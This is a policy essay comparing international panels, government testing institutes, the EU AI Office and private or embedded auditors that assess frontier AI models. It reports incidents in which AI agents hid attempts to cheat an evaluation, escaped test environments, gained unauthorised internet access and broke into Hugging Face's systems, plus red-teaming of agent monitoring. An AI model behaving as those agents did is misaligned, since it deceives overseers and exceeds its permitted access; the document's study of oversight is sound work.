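In July 2024, before the UN panel existed, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative held an expert workshop on how the various international efforts should fit together. In the paper that came out of it, Pouget and colleagues argue that no single body can produce an assessment that is fast, rigorous, broad and acceptable to every government. Including more countries slows the work, and relying on peer-reviewed research excludes the newest information, much of which belongs to companies.

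They therefore propose two reports. The UN would run a process like the IPCC's, in which scientists and member states spend several years writing a report together on a wide range of AI's risks and benefits. A separate body of independent scientists would report every year on only the risks of advanced AI. The two would share some advisers, experts or staff, but would stay separate enough that the UN's politics did not slow the independent scientists down.

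They consider three possible hosts for the second report. The network of national AI safety institutes was the natural successor to the British effort, but its future was uncertain. The OECD had done similar work well, but its membership is fairly exclusive. The International Science Council, a non-governmental body, is less geopolitically contentious but has weaker funding.

| Process | Who writes | What governments control | Scope | Timetable |
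|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Scientists, mostly from governments' nominations | The outline and every line of the summary | Climate change | Five to seven years |
| Proposed UN track | Scientists together with member states | The topics and the agreed findings | Wide range of AI risks and benefits | Several years |
| UN panel | 40 experts | The appointments | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Yearly, plus briefs |
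| Proposed scientists' track | Independent scientists | Very little | Risks of advanced AI | Yearly |
| *International AI Safety Report* | A team that the chair appoints | Comments through nominees | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Yearly, plus updates |

There are now two reports, but the UN set up the kind of process that Pouget and colleagues had advised against. They warned that a purely scientist-led process under the UN could water down the material on AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving every government. The UN panel is led by scientists, reports yearly and leaves governments out of the drafting, yet it covers the broad range of subjects that Pouget and colleagues wanted for the slow, political track.

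The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative made another proposal while governments were negotiating the resolution. Its *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested an advisory council that could amend the report's language by a two-thirds majority and would approve the final version by consensus if possible, and otherwise by the same majority. The General Assembly didn't adopt this proposal, which would have removed the single-country veto that makes IPCC sessions so slow.

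The General Assembly's choice looks better in late 2026 than the proposal's warning implied. A panel that needed member states to agree on its text could hardly have published anything four months after its first meeting. The United States and its rivals would also have had a say over findings about American companies. But as Pouget and colleagues predicted, governments don't have to explain themselves when they ignore the findings, because none has agreed to them.

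Governments could recover some of that commitment without editing the science. In IPBES, the biodiversity panel that Pouget and colleagues offer as another model, member states help decide the objectives, scope and outline before the scientists begin. An AI panel could copy that step and leave out the approval session. Each government could then promise to publish a response within, say, 90 days, stating which findings it accepts and why it rejects any others.

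### One chair for both reports

Having Bengio lead both reports has practical advantages. The 2026 safety report dropped subjects such as bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage partly to complement the UN's work, and someone who knows both plans can prevent gaps and duplication. Bengio is also among the most respected researchers in the field, which helps a body with no track record yet get people to respond to its requests.

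The overlap goes well beyond one person. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf sit on the UN panel and were senior advisers to the 2026 safety report. *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) lists among its authors Balaraman Ravindran, another member of the UN panel, and Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat. Pouget and colleagues recommended some sharing of experts and staff but warned against too much entanglement.

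The resulting texts are similar. Both describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may act wrongly if they act early or too late if they wait for proof. The UN panel cites the earlier safety report for this idea and for the point about developer goodwill, so on both points it is partly repeating that report.

Bengio also has strong public views. At the launch of the preliminary report, Bengio said that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The statement is defensible, and an expert with no opinion about the main question in the field would be a strange choice for chair. But anyone who thinks Bengio is too pessimistic now has a reason to discount both the safety report and the UN panel's report. The risk is greater for the safety report, because its chair decides the final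 wording alone. At the UN, Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa and needs the agreement of a broad majority of its 40 members.

The participating governments should appoint a different chair for the next safety report, preferably someone known to disagree with Bengio about how quickly the dangers will arrive. They can keep the shared advisers. Agreement between the two reports would then be more informative than it is now.

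### What a panel can do without access to unreleased models

A panel that works from published research can settle what terms mean, separate well-supported claims from weak ones and identify what nobody knows yet. This is most valuable to governments that cannot test models themselves. The UN panel cites a UN finding that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions about governing AI. Without such a panel, their officials would have to rely on developers' announcements or on what a larger ally told them.

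The panel can also explain an incident after it happens. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September, covered this incident. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, hidden their attempts to cheat on an evaluation and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's finding that several protections had failed at once: network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring and response.

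Two months is quick for a committee of 40, but the panel could draw on an investigation of the incident by the testing organisation METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, included the figure of about 1,200 agents. Without an investigator who had access, the panel would have had little to synthesise beyond OpenAI's own account.

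The brief also shows the limits of published evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the announcement of the brief, offers two possible explanations for what went wrong. The more ordinary one is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity and its safeguards had not kept pace with what the agents could do. The more worrying one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they are doing. Better network security would deal with much of the first problem but might do nothing about the second. To find out how much each contributed, an investigator would want to examine how OpenAI trained the agents and perhaps retrain some with changes, but the panel has no power to ask for either.

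The panel was careful not to predict a severe loss of control, but less careful when it declared that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". One incident at one company, even combined with the wider research the panel reviewed, is thin support for a claim about safeguards in general.

Before a release, the panels can do very little. Neither can determine whether a developer's next model would help someone make a weapon, or whether a company is running a more dangerous system internally. In its preliminary report, the UN panel lists malicious use of chemical and biological technology by non-state actors among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. It knows of studies in which AI lowers the expertise an attacker needs, but the extent of the danger remains poorly understood. Reading more papers will help the panels only if someone runs the right experiments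 and publishes the results.

Giving a panel direct access to unreleased models would probably be a mistake. Forty part-time experts from almost as many countries would be hard to protect against espionage, and the United States, where most of the leading developers are, already distrusts the UN panel. Access would also slow the panel down, since members would have to negotiate what they could publish. After the September brief, the UN Secretary-General encouraged experts from frontier developers and AI safety institutes to engage with the panel. This approach is more promising, but those experts can choose not to engage.

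To give an international panel a dependable supply of test results, a government that has its own testing institute could require it to publish results the panel can cite, with dangerous details removed, within a fixed period after each model's release. The panel could then state, for each finding on frontier AI, whether the evidence came from the developer, a tester the developer hired or a public institute. Readers now have to work that out from several hundred references.

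## Choosing the issuer: government testing institutes

A government testing institute can test a model itself if it can get access to it, while a panel of part-time professors has to wait for someone else to do the testing. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public in April 2026 because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

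A government institute can also use classified information. To judge whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which parts of the job are hard, and governments classify much of that knowledge. CEPA, a US think tank, points out that national institutes have security information that developers lack. MeriTalk reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, thinks private testers don't have the capacity or the security clearances to replace government reviews.

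Permanent staff can run the same tests on successive models, which makes the results comparable over time. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since November 2023. It can therefore report that, in one set of its cyber tests, the length of the tasks models complete has been doubling every few months, and that the doubling has sped up.

Testing also carries dangers that reading papers does not. In July 2026 UK AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 cyber test runs with agents powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents reached real systems, though the institute found no resulting harm, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The risks came from internet access, tools, login credentials and reduced safeguards. Testers need some of these to find out what a model can do. An institute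 that asks for models with the safeguards off has to contain them better than OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in.

### UK AISI

Rishi Sunak created the AI Safety Institute as prime minister in 2023, without an Act of Parliament. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers can change its purpose as easily as they set it up. In February 2025 the department renamed it the AI Security Institute, and it took on a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, saw this as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence, which it considers a security risk in itself. If the AI Security Institute began helping the armed forces adopt these systems, it would have a reason to prefer reassuring results.

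The institute has access agreements with companies including OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). CEPA credits it with finding more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, all of which OpenAI fixed before release. CEPA's article is friendly to the institute and quotes Herbie Bradley, who helped set it up, crediting its success to early political will, freedom to operate, money and talented staff. Even so, finding faults and getting them fixed before release is the most useful thing a tester without legal powers can do, and developers probably keep cooperating because they benefit.

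The AI Security Institute publishes some evaluations of single models, such as Mythos, and shares its testing software, Inspect, as open source. Its first public account of trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, appeared two years after testing began and combines results from many models. A minister can use the report to see how fast capabilities are growing, but it is less help to a hospital or bank choosing between two products. Without a statute, nothing obliges the institute to publish a result for every model it tests.

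The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, assessed UK AISI in July 2026. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises its conclusion that UK AISI has built world-class technical capacity but relies on companies' goodwill and has no connection to a regulator that could act on its findings. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when someone identifies a harm. This is a criticism of British law more than of the testers. The new powers could go to UK AISI or to a separate regulator that uses its results. A separate regulator seems better, because developers may be less frank with testers who can also punish them, and because it keeps the assessment of risk apart from the decision about how to respond.

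Ministers have not taken up the proposal. The British government had earlier committed to legislation covering the most powerful AI systems. After the July incidents, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out a law, eWeek reports. By early December, Andy Burnham, the prime minister, had indicated that agreement on international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). UK AISI will therefore probably enter 2027 with no more legal power than it had in 2023.

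A British law would not solve every access problem either, because most of the leading developers are American. In July 2026 a House of Commons committee warned that the United Kingdom might not be able to rely even on its allies for access to advanced AI, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). Parliament could require a company to submit a model before selling it in Britain, but it could do little if the US government stopped the company from sending the model abroad, or if the company chose to sell it only elsewhere.

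### The American centre

The US centre began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. Under President Trump it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and then CAISSI. The first change replaced "safety" in the name with "innovation", which suggests a different purpose for the office. Developers and foreign governments have little basis for predicting what the centre will be doing in three years.

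Congress gave the US centre up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts that at about an eighth of the British institute's budget, an even wider gap than in Transformer's figures. The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months. Since then, the head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, has also been its acting director.

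In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and it had not resumed by 8 November. The Associated Press compares the centre with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose staff crash cars into walls, share the data with the public and set national safety standards. CAISI still has agreements to test models, but it gives AI buyers neither public data nor a binding standard.

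Critics also fear that the informal reporting line to the White House will lead to muted findings. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, points to the officials now running AI policy. Trump has put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, whose members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Toh argues that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy, and that risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights will get less attention.

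Supporters of the new line hope it will bring the centre prominence and money. They can point to the export controls on Mythos and Fable, which the centre's tests seem to have barely influenced. If the White House is going to decide anyway, it would be better if the people who tested the model could report their findings there directly.

The supporters are right that an assessor needs access to decision-makers. But the centre could brief the White House and also publish the same findings, with dangerous details removed, so that anybody could compare the advice with the decision. At present it publishes nothing, and its acting director has another full-time job and no fixed term. Under those conditions, outsiders could not tell if somebody changed a finding. The centre seems to have stopped publishing before the White House line began, so the line probably did not cause the halt, but it makes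 the halt harder to excuse.

### The June order and what happened next

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. It directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk reports that the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

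*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, interprets the order as reinforcing a state's claim to see and assess a model before anyone else. If developers treat UK AISI as one of the other trusted partners, it might receive American models up to a month after the US government does, and have less time to test them before release.

The administration also restricted models even though it had no licensing system. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes two interventions during the summer, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6, as regulation improvised in response to fears about cyberattacks. Officials who publicly favoured deregulation admitted in private that they could not leave the companies entirely alone.

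This combination is bad for developers and the public. The order doesn't connect the testers' findings to any decision, so a company can volunteer its model for 30 days of testing and still not know what result would lead the government to block it. If the company refuses testing, the government may restrict the model anyway. A licensing law would at least have to state who decides and on what grounds.

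### Bills in Congress

Several bills would make the centre's position more secure. On 25 June the House science committee unanimously approved one by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte called that amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire.

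In the Senate, a bill by the Republican Todd Young would also write the centre into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards. Its Democratic co-sponsor, Maria Cantwell, later went further in an October framework, under which NIST would set standards for frontier models, government and private testers would check the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers comply. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the framework has no legislative text or enforcement mechanism yet.

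According to a committee aide, Cantwell's framework might have government experts test whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon, and private testers examine whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. This would give government testers a sensible role even when developers also hire outside auditors. But the division shouldn't be strict, since UK AISI's tests in July produced some of the best public evidence about agents leaving their test environments.

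The *American AI Security Act*, which Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would give testing to a different agency, the National Security Agency (NSA). As MeriTalk describes the bill, the Commerce Department would write the rules, and developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it or deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to share information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but could also go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

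The deadline protects companies from endless delay and gives the NSA a reason to finish, but it would also let dangerous models through if the NSA were short of staff. A law could avoid this by giving the NSA a short extension whenever it had already found a serious problem. The bill's list of harms seems to leave out loss of control except where it leads to one of the named threats, which is odd for a bill introduced four months after the Hugging Face incident.

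The NSA has secure facilities and expertise in cyberattacks that CAISSI lacks, but anyone outside the US government would consider it a poor official assessor. It keeps most of its work secret, and it exploits software flaws to spy, so it may want to use the capability it is supposed to warn about. Foreign governments would have little reason to trust its assessment of an American product. The bill would be better if CAISSI issued a public finding and the NSA contributed classified tests.

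Other US bills would have the Commerce Department license private verifiers. Axios reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers a federal agency modelled on the aviation regulator, with the power from its first day to block a release. Critics of such schemes fear that certification would be much easier for the largest companies, which already have lawyers, security teams and government contacts, than for their smaller rivals.

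### The EU AI Office

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had powers that the British and American institutes lack. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three. The Office can demand documents and information from any provider of a general-purpose model. It can evaluate the model itself. It can also require the provider to comply with the law, reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

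The European Commission's *Article 92* page sets out when the AI Office can evaluate a model. The Office must first consult a board of member states. It can then test a model if it could not get enough information from documents to judge whether the company is complying, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk (roughly, a large-scale risk from the most capable models). It can ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the work. Article 92 does not give the Office routine access to every model before release, so UK AISI, which has no legal powers, may see more unreleased models than the Office does.

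The Office may also have too few people to use its powers often. In May, Christoph described the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. In a report, the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The Office began by asking the largest companies how they use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor those models after release. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).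 She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. In that case, a fine for withholding information would not help much, and the Office would have to examine logs or test the agents itself.

### The scientific panel and its alerts

The Commission appointed the 60 independent experts on the Office's scientific panel in June 2026, for renewable two-year terms. They must not have a job or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence, and their declarations of interest are public. At least four-fifths must come from EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and each of these countries should have one to three members if suitable people apply. Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, reports that member states pressured the Commission into accepting these quotas, and doubts that countries as small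 as Malta or Cyprus could each supply an expert on frontier AI. The final list does include many specialists, among them Bengio, who also sits on two other official scientific bodies, and Miles Brundage, who led the paper *Frontier AI Auditing*.

The panel's most unusual power is the *qualified alert*, a formal warning to the AI Office about a model. The European Commission's *Article 90* page gives the grounds for one, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lays down the procedure:

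1. Members of the panel decide to prepare an alert, which they can do without waiting for the Office to ask. They need reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.
2. They set out the facts and their reasons, name a contact at the company and add any other relevant information.
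3. The panel votes. An alert needs a majority of all members, so at least 31 of the 60.
4. The panel sends the alert to the AI Office through a secure channel. The Office has two weeks to deal with it, but if it asks for more information, the two weeks do not start until it has a complete alert.
5. The Office either closes the alert or decides to demand information, evaluate the model or require the company to act. It must inform the board of member states before it does any of these.
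6. If the Office acts, the panel's secretariat consults the chair and appoints three people to advise the Commission on the measures.

An alert cannot restrict a model, but the Office must decide within a short time whether to investigate. An alert can also lead the Commission to classify a model as having systemic risk, which adds duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026).

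The procedure has some weak points. If a third of its members agree, the panel can ask the Office to obtain confidential documents, but the Office may refuse. If the Office obtains them, only the member leading the task and two contributors may see them, so the other members would have to rely largely on their colleagues' account when voting on an alert. The Commission pays members for tasks the Office requests, but not for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. The Office also helps run the panel's secretariat. The Office must give the panel reasons for refusing a request for documents, but the regulation doesn't require it to give reasons for closing an alert. The Commission should add that requirement and publish the reasons, with trade secrets removed, because an alert is most useful when the Office would rather not act.

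There is no public sign that the panel has issued an alert. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes the panel's work but mentions no alert. The panel may still have issued one, since it sends alerts securely and the regulation does not list them among the documents to publish.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models in the year before its full powers began in August 2026. But it did not appoint the panel until June 2026. In October the panel held a special meeting on agents escaping human control and then contributed to the questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. It was reasonable not to issue an alert, because the Office was already investigating and would have learned little from one. As a result, nobody has seen how the alert procedure works when the panel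 and the Office disagree.

### Comparing the three

| | UK AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Ministerial decision; no statute | Commerce Department decision; bills would add a statute | AI Act |
| Access | By agreement, often before release | By agreement; up to 30 days before other partners under the June order | Legal right to documents, and to models under set conditions |
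| Publication | Some evaluations of single models, plus combined trends | Halted by August 2026 | Panel's opinions, without confidential material; alerts not listed |
| Protection from ministers | None in law | None in law; the administration fired a director within days | National ministers cannot direct it, but it belongs to the Commission |

A government setting up an office to assess individual models should model it on UK AISI, because legal access is little use to an office that cannot run the tests. It should then add a right to obtain models before release, which neither the British nor the European arrangement fully provides. A country without a large market may be unable to enforce that right and will do better to join a larger partner's tests. UK AISI already has an agreement with its Australian counterpart to share research findings.

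None of the three has strong protection from politicians. British ministers have used their power over UK AISI fairly gently so far, but a future government could cut its budget or redirect it without asking Parliament. A statute could give a director a fixed term, although in the United States how much that protected the director would depend on the law on removing agency heads. The AI Office is harder for any single national government to pressure, but Virkkunen, a politician, oversees it and announces its investigations. The Commission also has to think about trade with the United States when it considers penalties for American companies.

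A fixed deadline for publishing test results, which the international panels need anyway, would take less effort than any of these reforms and could start at once. CAISI had been publishing reports, so members of Congress could ask why it had stopped. If each institute also had to state publicly when it had not tested a model, anyone could see soon after the deadline that a report was missing.

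## Choosing the issuer: private auditors and licensed verifiers

Private organisations already do some of the testing that governments lack the staff or legal power to do. A developer can hire an auditor of its choice, under a contract that sets what the auditor sees and what it may publish. A government can also license or designate verifiers, so that a public authority decides who is qualified. The same non-profit could work under both arrangements, but its findings would have a different status in each. A hired auditor's report is official only if a law or a government gives it some role.

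### The auditors in the White House accord

Infosecurity Magazine reports that, besides the outside auditor and the board committee, the accord of 29 September 2026 asks each company for internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, and for an internal team that makes sure those controls work. President Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic but told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

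The six companies first agreed dates for the accord on 3 December. By 31 December each should form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum standards for those controls, and should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

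This order is awkward because the auditor arrives up to a month before the standards it would presumably check the company against, and the board committee could review compliance before the auditor has found anything. The auditor's job has also become less clear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls work, but in the White House statement that CNA quotes, the internal team and the auditor are there "to monitor model safety", which sounds like ongoing oversight of the models.

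The accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, so a large consultancy and a three-person non-profit could presumably both qualify. None of the four layers produces anything public, so a board could keep a damning report to itself.

It is also unsettled who will check the auditors. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House task force, suggested in October that auditors could report to boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports him saying that the government was not "just going to sit around and wait" for companies to report on themselves, but that the task force was still considering how to verify compliance. The task force has 120 days from its creation on 4 October to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary,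 *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That report would be a good place to ask each company to publish its auditor's name and the audit's scope and end date, because outsiders need those facts to tell whether a company has kept its promise.

### Embedded evaluators

Two of the signatories had already made more ambitious commitments. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who have employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, and who usually work from its offices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar commitment soon afterwards.

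Most outside testers have examined models before release through an external interface. This can teach them a good deal about the model, but little about how the company restrains the AI agents it uses in its own research. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that evaluators working on site can examine these controls and investigate unexpected findings. They compare the arrangement to inspections of nuclear plants, banks and meat factories. The comparison is a little generous, because embedded evaluators enter at the company's invitation and lack those inspectors' legal authority.

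The early trials were small. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company did not know about. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, had six days on site at OpenAI. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was so large that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, as Charnock and colleagues report. The UN panel relied on this investigation for its September brief.

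Anthropic's current arrangement goes further. Since October, six METR employees have had company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluator:

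- At the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a company risk report on these terms.
- At the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact the report, and the evaluator can challenge the redactions in public.
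- At the highest tier, which only METR has reached, they get employee-like access and similar publication rights.

A new evaluator therefore has to earn the right to publish by working well with the company it evaluates. Anthropic reasonably says that new firms need time to learn how its models operate, but the arrangement also gives a new firm a reason to be agreeable in its first report.

### The dispute over publication

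Amodei had said that outside evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But in negotiations as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Three days later, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position with some evaluators.

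Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its past evaluators had controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

OpenAI's terms had been tighter that summer. When METR and Redwood looked for weaknesses in its internal monitoring system, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. According to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, OpenAI also changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face incident and removed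 non-public data, though the researchers said the main conclusions survived.

Companies have a real problem protecting their secrets, because an outside evaluator with employee-like access will see information that a competitor would pay for, and that information is often relevant to the risk. One remedy under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a single exercise, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes. An exclusivity rule would protect secrets, but it would make such exercises very hard to repeat, and comparing companies is among the most useful things an outsider can do.

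METR asked developers in October to allow private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access. More than 200 researchers signed an open letter demanding independence, broad access and protection from retaliation. A government that wants to rely on an evaluator's reports should at least insist that the evaluator can always disclose any redaction and whether it affected the conclusions.

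### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic is the best available example of what a hired auditor can do with deep access, although METR took no money. METR examined how much AI is speeding up AI research inside the company. If research speeds up, dangerous capabilities arrive sooner, and everyone else has less time to prepare.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. METR relies on donations, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the work began before the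 embedded arrangement and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8.

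That interval understates the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to the tests than competitors' models. Members of METR's team also disagreed with one another, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

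METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. This number deserves little weight because it comes from interviews and informal Slack polls. In May, METR (2026) had itself criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and earlier research on how badly people calibrate such answers.

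Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

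thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the study, that the redactions covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore learn that METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck to further progress, but not what METR examined. This is a serious loss, because whether the acceleration will continue matters more than its exact size.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and an outsider cannot tell which reason explains a particular deletion.

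METR also disagreed with Anthropic's account of how much AI had sped up the company's research. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

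The gap between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further and wrote that they seemed to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

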